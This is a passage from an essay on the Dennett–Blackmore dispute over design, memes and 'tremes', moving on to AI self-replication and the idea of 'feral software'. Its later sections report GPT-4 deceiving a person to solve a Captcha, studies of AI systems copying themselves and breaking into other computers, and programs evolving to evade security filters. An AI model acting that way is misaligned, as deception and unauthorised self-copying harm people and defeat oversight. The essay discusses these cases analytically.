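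The analogy describes copying well but leaves out where the template came from. A designer may have calculated how the hull would behave, tested it on a computer and changed it before the factory made any boats. The production line copies the result very accurately whether the design came from a lucky accident or years of study.

### Silicon Valley as a test case

Dennett had written in a draft that some of the biggest changes in culture now come from concentrated research and development. Richerson disagreed, beginning his comment with "Nuts Dan!" and calling Silicon Valley a "Darwinian pressure cooker". He argued that engineers learn as much accumulated knowledge as possible, then look for small improvements to existing designs. Start-ups combine these improvements with older ideas, and fierce market competition determines which products survive.

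Dennett replied that this was what Darwin had called methodical selection. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who choose animals to produce a particular kind of offspring. He then described unconscious selection, in which people breed from their best dogs without planning to change the breed, and finally natural selection, which needs no mind. Engineers and investors resemble the methodical breeders. They rule out most possibilities before trying anything, and they test the rest with brains good at detecting quality.

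This reply places Silicon Valley away from the most Darwinian corner of the diagram, but still within Darwinian evolution. In 1999 Dennett had followed Darwin in treating methodical and unconscious selection as special cases of natural selection, in which human choices are part of the environment.

Richerson and Dennett were describing different stages of the same process. Engineers use a great deal of understanding to make a product work, but they are much worse at predicting whether people will want it. Venture capitalists back many companies expecting most to fail, which would make little sense if they could pick the successes in advance.

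### Boudry's criticism of panmemetics

In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Boudry (2018) welcomed Dennett's new emphasis on design and contrasted it with what he called panmemetics, the view that all of culture consists of selfish memes exploiting human brains. *Panmemetics* (2019), a blog post that quotes Boudry's argument at length, equates this view with Blackmore's.

Boudry objected that panmemetics leaves little or no room for human autonomy and creativity, because it implies that our thoughts control us. He also thought it makes useful and harmful inventions look alike. If folk songs and annoying earworms are both viruses of the mind, the theory can't explain why one is better than the other. Nor can it explain why science is better than superstition.

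Blackmore would probably accept much of what Boudry says about autonomy, since she doesn't believe in free will. Whether that counts against her view depends on arguments about the self that theories of cultural evolution can't settle. She still accepts that people are creative, and she explains creativity as the combination and selection of memes inside a person's head.

His other objection seems too strong. Biologists can tell a parasite from a helpful gut bacterium by its effect on the host, and Blackmore can sort memes in the same way. It is harder for her to say what counts as help. The blog post defends her kind of memetics but points out that people may get some of their preferences from memes. A cult might teach its members to value exactly what it gives them, so their satisfaction wouldn't show that the cult was good for them. Dennett faced this difficulty too, because he also thought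 that culture shapes what people want. A theory of how ideas spread also can't show which of them are true, so telling science from superstition takes evidence about the world.

Boudry and Hofhuis, in *Parasites of the mind* (2018), reject panmemetics but still use the meme's-eye view for cases such as the witch-hunts.

Dennett answered that he had given his account of de-Darwinizing partly to distance himself from panmemetics. He agreed that the meme's perspective is "often of vanishing utility" for modern culture. But he disliked Boudry's term because it seemed to reserve the word "meme" for things that nobody had designed. He wrote that designed memes are just as subject to natural selection "in the end" as domesticated animals and genetically modified plants.

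Dennett had illustrated this in 1999 with a story about the composer Leonard Bernstein. In 1955 Bernstein, who had plenty of honours but no hit songs, described how he and a friend had tried and failed to write one by imitating music they considered idiotic. He had his hits a few years later with *West Side Story*, but his skill had not enabled him to write one on demand.

Dennett was close to Blackmore on this point. In 2010 Blackmore wrote that bikes, cars and computers are all around us because they have won the competition to get people to copy them, though she didn't deny that people had designed them.

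### Better copying and better understanding

Much of the original dispute comes from Blackmore and Dennett using different measures. Blackmore looks at how accurately people and machines copy information, how long it lasts and how many copies they make. Dennett looked at how far understanding guides the changes people make and the versions they choose. Understanding can guide more of these changes and choices while Blackmore's measures also increase.

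Suppose that one in every hundred changes traditional builders make to a kayak improves it. An engineer who understands how water flows around a hull might improve it with one in ten. A factory could then make thousands of nearly identical copies of the better boat. This would make culture more Darwinian by Blackmore's measure, because the copying has improved, but less Darwinian by Dennett's, because the search for better designs has become less random.

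Dennett made a similar point at Santa Fe, writing that as people become more discerning, accurate copying remains important but the search gets narrower and more efficient. He added that ill-informed people may ruin things faster this way, since they can also rule out the best options.

Blackmore's measure can't show that Dennett was wrong about the search. In 2014 she expected digital technology to make variation more random, but said she knew of no non-trivial examples. She had believed, from what she had read, that guided variation was always destructive. After the workshop she wanted to find out when it speeds up the search and when it leads into a trap.

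Blackmore can reply that evolution doesn't need random variation. As John Wilkins argues in *Darwinian evolution for culture*, biological mutations are not all equally likely, so a bias towards some variants doesn't stop a process from being Darwinian. This seems right, so deliberate design doesn't make culture entirely non-Darwinian. But it can still make culture less Darwinian, and Dennett cared about this difference of degree. Godfrey-Smith noted that if people choose well enough, good designs can recur and accumulate without imitation and selection. For example, engineers who can all calculate the right thickness for a beam don't need to copy it from one another.

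Blackmore and Dennett also disagreed about whether understanding is something more than evolution inside the head. Her view requires ideas to be copied with variation as a person thinks, and to survive because of how they differ. An architect's rejected sketches show variation and selection, but they don't show that the ideas behind them were copied the way genes or spoken words are. Dennett also believed that brains work through competition between many parts, but he thought this competition produced a person who could foresee problems, and that this foresight affected how culture changed afterwards.

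Their disagreement matters when someone has to explain a particular piece of culture. The engineer's intentions usually explain a bridge's shape better than an account of how bridge designs compete to be copied, but they explain much less about why a design becomes popular. *Dennett on De-Darwinizing of Culture* (2015), a blog post about one of his talks, points out that people write every song deliberately but have little control over which songs catch on. Dennett's case is stronger for how people make things than for how those things spread.

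Researchers could test the part about spreading by asking music publishers or investors to predict which new songs or products will succeed. If their forecasts improved over the decades, understanding would be replacing some of the trial and error. If they didn't, Dennett could still be right about design, but Blackmore would have good reason to say that selection decides what lasts.

The two also expected different futures. Dennett wrote in 2014 that science and better technology might help individuals come closer to being the intelligent designers they had always imagined themselves to be. Blackmore thought automated systems for searching and evaluating were already beginning to take over the designer's job.

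## Whether machines can copy and select ideas without people

Blackmore's belief that automated systems are taking over the designer's job comes from a theory she first presented in a 2008 TED lecture. She argued that computers were producing a third replicator, after genes and memes. Dennett wrote about computers mainly as tools that people might trust too much. But in October 2023, six months before he died, he told an interviewer that the kind of replication Blackmore had described was already possible.

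### Blackmore's third replicator

Blackmore (2009), in *Evolution's Third Replicator*, called humans "Earth's Pandoran species", after the woman in Greek myth who opened a box and couldn't put back what came out. She set out the full argument a year later in *Temes*. Genes built bodies to carry them, and one of those bodies, an upright ape, learned to imitate. The ape's brain then became the machinery that copied memes. Much later, people built computers to store and copy their memes. If computers also begin to change the information they hold and choose which versions to copy, then computers, a product of memes, will have become the copying machinery for something else, which Blackmore called a "teme", short for technological meme. She later changed the name to "treme" because "teme" caused confusion.

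Hans-Cees Speel, who read the essay, asked why this needed a new name, since governments and religions are made of ordinary memes and also grow beyond anything their members understand or want. Blackmore replied that the question had frustrated her for years: "My intuition suggested something new but logic found no reason why." She settled it by going back to the three steps of evolution. An institution depends on people to pass on its rules, alter them and choose between them, so its rules are memes. The same is true of nearly everything on the internet, because people took the photographs and wrote the songs, and other people decided to share them. Digital information becomes a treme only when machines do all the copying, varying and selecting.

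In 2010, Blackmore guessed that the amount of information meeting that standard was tiny but growing. Her candidates included search engines, automatically generated spam sites, and computer worms that keep spreading after their creators abandon them. None of these clearly passes her test. A search engine selects pages, but it relies heavily on which pages people have linked to and clicked on. An abandoned worm copies itself without help but usually stays the same.

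In the National Humanities Center's comments on the essay (2010), another reader, Naomi Most, pointed out that it was unclear where useful variation would come from, because computers copy almost perfectly and a program with a random error will usually not run. Language models have since become one source of such variation, because they can rewrite a program in many ways that still work.

John Wilkins made a more basic objection on his blog Evolving Thoughts, in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009). He remembered watching someone extract pure DNA, a "smoky white goo" that sat in its test tube without copying anything. DNA needs a cell, and the cell needs an environment. Wilkins therefore thought that evolution depends on "reproducers", the philosopher Jim Griesemer's term for things that develop and produce offspring resembling themselves. Machines that made more machines would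 be reproducers and would evolve. But every new species also reproduces and evolves, and Wilkins saw nothing special about a third replicator.

This argument seems hasty. Blackmore was counting copying systems, and a new species of beetle copies DNA with the same system as the old one. Imitation was a new way of copying, and it allowed customs to change much faster than genes. Wilkins's point about the test tube is harder to answer. A computer file is just as inert without a processor, software and electricity, so anyone who says that machines evolve on their own has to explain who keeps them running.

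Blackmore's claims became firmer over time. *Tremes*, on her website, lists a 2015 newspaper article under the title "AI is already evolving beyond our control". In *The new evolution* (2023), she again made the case to *New Scientist* readers for replicators other than genes. Her 2024 encyclopedia chapter cited the growth of artificial intelligence and systems that communicate without human involvement as signs that tremes are escaping human control, and added that people can no longer stop the process. Communication between machines is weak evidence that tremes are escaping, though, because two systems can exchange messages without any version of a message spreading at the expense of another.

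### Dennett on tools that work without understanding

Most of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* describes a movement from blind trial and error towards deliberate planning. In the last chapter, Dennett argued that engineers had begun to move back towards trial and error, and he called the result "post-intelligent design". Because they understand how evolution works, they can set up a search that finds good designs and let it run. Biochemists, for example, breed new proteins by making many random variants and keeping the best, without needing to understand why those work.

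Dennett put deep learning in the same group. A deep learning system is a network with many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them to improve the network's answers. No programmer writes the rules the network ends up following, and often nobody can say what they are. Dennett saw this as another case of competence without comprehension. The comparison with blind search is looser here than for proteins, because at each step of training a calculation shows which way to change the connections to reduce the error.

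Dennett worried less that machines would seize power than that people would overestimate how much their tools understood and hand over decisions too early. Medicine was one of his examples. If a diagnostic system makes fewer mistakes than doctors, it is hard to justify ignoring it, but doctors who always defer to it may lose the skill they need to notice when it is wrong.

Dennett's 2017 estimate of what such systems could do is out of date. He thought they could tell things apart without noticing why the differences mattered, and that people still had to make use of the patterns they found. By 2025 AlphaEvolve, a system described below, was using patterns learned from human code to write new algorithms.

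Dennett's warning about trust has held up better than his estimate. Mathematicians can run a proof through Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and accept the result without deciding whether the system that wrote the proof understood it. But most decisions that people might hand to a machine, such as whether to operate on a patient, can't be checked this way.

### Counterfeit people and feral software

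By 2023 Dennett was much more alarmed. In *The Problem of Counterfeit People*, published in *The Atlantic* that May, he warned that anyone could now use AI to make fake people who would pass for real online. If nobody can tell whom they are talking to, they can't know whose word to trust. He added that, unlike nuclear bombs, these fakes "can reproduce". But he also described them as manipulating people into helping them reproduce. If so, people are still doing some of the copying, much as they do when they forward a chain letter, and the fakes are closer to memes than to tremes.

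He went further that October in the Tufts Now interview *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*. Darwin observed that domestication depends on controlling reproduction. Rats, pigeons and bedbugs have evolved to live alongside people, but nobody decides which of them breed. Feral pigs descend from domesticated animals that escaped this control, and they can be very destructive. Dennett said "feral synanthropic software", meaning software that lives among people but escapes their control, had already arrived.

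He then credited Blackmore with the idea of tremes, which other software can copy, "taking the human being right out of the picture". He said people had known about this possibility for 20 or 30 years, and that recent experiments had shown "it's possible right now". He had therefore changed his mind more about when this could happen than whether it could.

The only experiment Dennett went on to describe doesn't support the claim. During safety tests of GPT-4, the model got a person to solve a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by pretending to have poor eyesight. The model deceived someone but didn't copy itself. The outside testers had been checking whether GPT-4 could replicate on its own, and OpenAI's system card for the model (2023) reports that they found it ineffective at doing so. Dennett also told Tufts Now that accurate copying and fast mutation are enough for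 evolution. Blackmore's test also requires selection, and in 2023 people still made most of the decisions about which software to keep.

Dennett and Blackmore still disagreed about what people could do. In *The Atlantic* Dennett wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people or passing them on, and to make the responsible companies liable. He also proposed digital watermarks, modelled on the hidden pattern that lets colour copiers recognise banknotes. Blackmore had told a reader in 2010, "You cannot gain control over a vast dynamic process from the inside." She accepted that people would influence the process, as genetic engineers influence biological evolution. But she thought humans might end up like mitochondria, which were once independent organisms and now supply energy inside other cells.

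Her statement is too general. Farmers are products of evolution too, and they control which of their cows breed. A better reason for pessimism is that imperfect controls act as selection. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post, compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. Suppose a security filter deletes 99% of a common type of rogue program on each sweep but only 50% of a rare type. If there are 10,000 common programs and 100 rare ones, two sweeps leave one common program and 25 rare ones. If the survivors can copy themselves, the population will soon consist mostly of programs that the filter is bad at catching. Fines and watermarks may discourage companies from releasing such programs, but they do little to stop copies already spreading without an owner.

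Biologists and philosophers have since joined this dispute. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The three want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks it is further off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that companies which choose systems for obedience are domesticating them, even in a ruthless market.

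Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that present systems have no drive to preserve themselves and will stay idle forever if nobody prompts them. The lack of such a drive matters less than his point about reproduction, because a flu virus evolves without one.

Müller and colleagues answer with two newer studies in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. In the other, models broke into other computers and installed copies of themselves there. So machines can now do the copying that Dennett said in 2023 they could do. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this self-copying isn't yet a consequence of evolution. For that, the copies would have to pass on differences that affected how many further copies they left.

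### Who copies, who varies and who selects

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and open evolution until they can measure when a system can evolve. Blackmore's three steps are a rough starting point for that measurement.

Machines had already passed the test when Blackmore proposed it. Around 2000 Bart de Boer, who worked in Luc Steels's laboratory in Brussels, ran simulations of agents that each had an artificial voice and ear but started with no vowels. One agent made a sound, and another answered with the nearest sound in its repertoire. If the first agent recognised the answer as its own vowel, both counted the exchange as a success. Agents kept the vowels that others could imitate and changed or dropped the rest. The populations settled on shared sets of vowels that resembled those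 of human languages. In Steels's Talking Heads experiment, software agents viewed coloured shapes through cameras and invented words for them, and shared vocabularies developed in a similar way.

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol used small mobile robots that watched each other move and imitated what they saw. Their sensors were poor, so the copies varied, and each robot then chose which observed movements to perform. *On the Evolution of Behaviors through Embodied Imitation* (2015), by Mehmet Erbas, Larry Bull and Winfield, describes a later series of experiments. Movements that were easier to copy accurately tended to emerge and last, as the theory of memes would predict, even though nobody had designed them.

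Winfield suggested to Blackmore in 2010 that his robots might be the closest thing yet to treme machines, but he doubted that the word "treme" was needed before technology had produced something comparable to human culture. The robots fitted only one of the two definitions Blackmore had just offered. They copied, varied and selected information, but the information consisted of movements and sounds and wasn't digital. She and Winfield later wrote about these experiments together.

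The example shows a weakness in the test. Simulations such as Tierra, in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computer time, had been doing all three steps digitally since the early 1990s. They count as tremes under either of Blackmore's 2010 definitions. Her 2024 definition also requires tremes to be independent of human control, which excludes a simulation that a researcher can switch off. This condition makes the idea alarming, but there is less evidence for it than for the other parts.

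AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the three steps to useful work. A language model suggests changes to a program that someone wants to improve, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system stores promising versions and gives some of them to the model as starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which had been known since 1969. It also sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of language models that it uses.

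But people wrote the scoring rule, and engineers decided whether to use the results. Dennett could call this methodical selection, with the machine as the breeder's very fast assistant. The variation isn't blind either, since the model has learned from a huge amount of human code which changes are likely to work. Blackmore could reply that machines now do much of the searching and judging that programmers used to do in their heads.

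| Case | Who copies | Who varies | Who selects | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steels's and de Boer's agents | Agents | Agents, partly at random | Agents, by a fixed rule | The game, the rule and the computers |
| Winfield's robots | Robots | Robots, through imperfect sensing | Robots, from what they have seen | The robots and their programs |
| AlphaEvolve | Software | A language model | An automatic evaluator | The goal, the scoring rule and the computers |
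| Models that copy themselves | The model | Nobody, if the copy is exact | Nobody yet | The original model and the computers |

People supply the machines in every case, and in AlphaEvolve they also decide what counts as success. Setting the goal gives them more control, because a programmer who dislikes what AlphaEvolve produces can change the scoring rule and get different programs in the next round. Supplying the machines gives much less control once copies can spread to computers whose owners haven't agreed to run them. Blackmore noted in 2010 that machines still needed people to run the power stations, but flu viruses also depend entirely on their hosts for copying, and the hosts have never been able to decide which strains spread.
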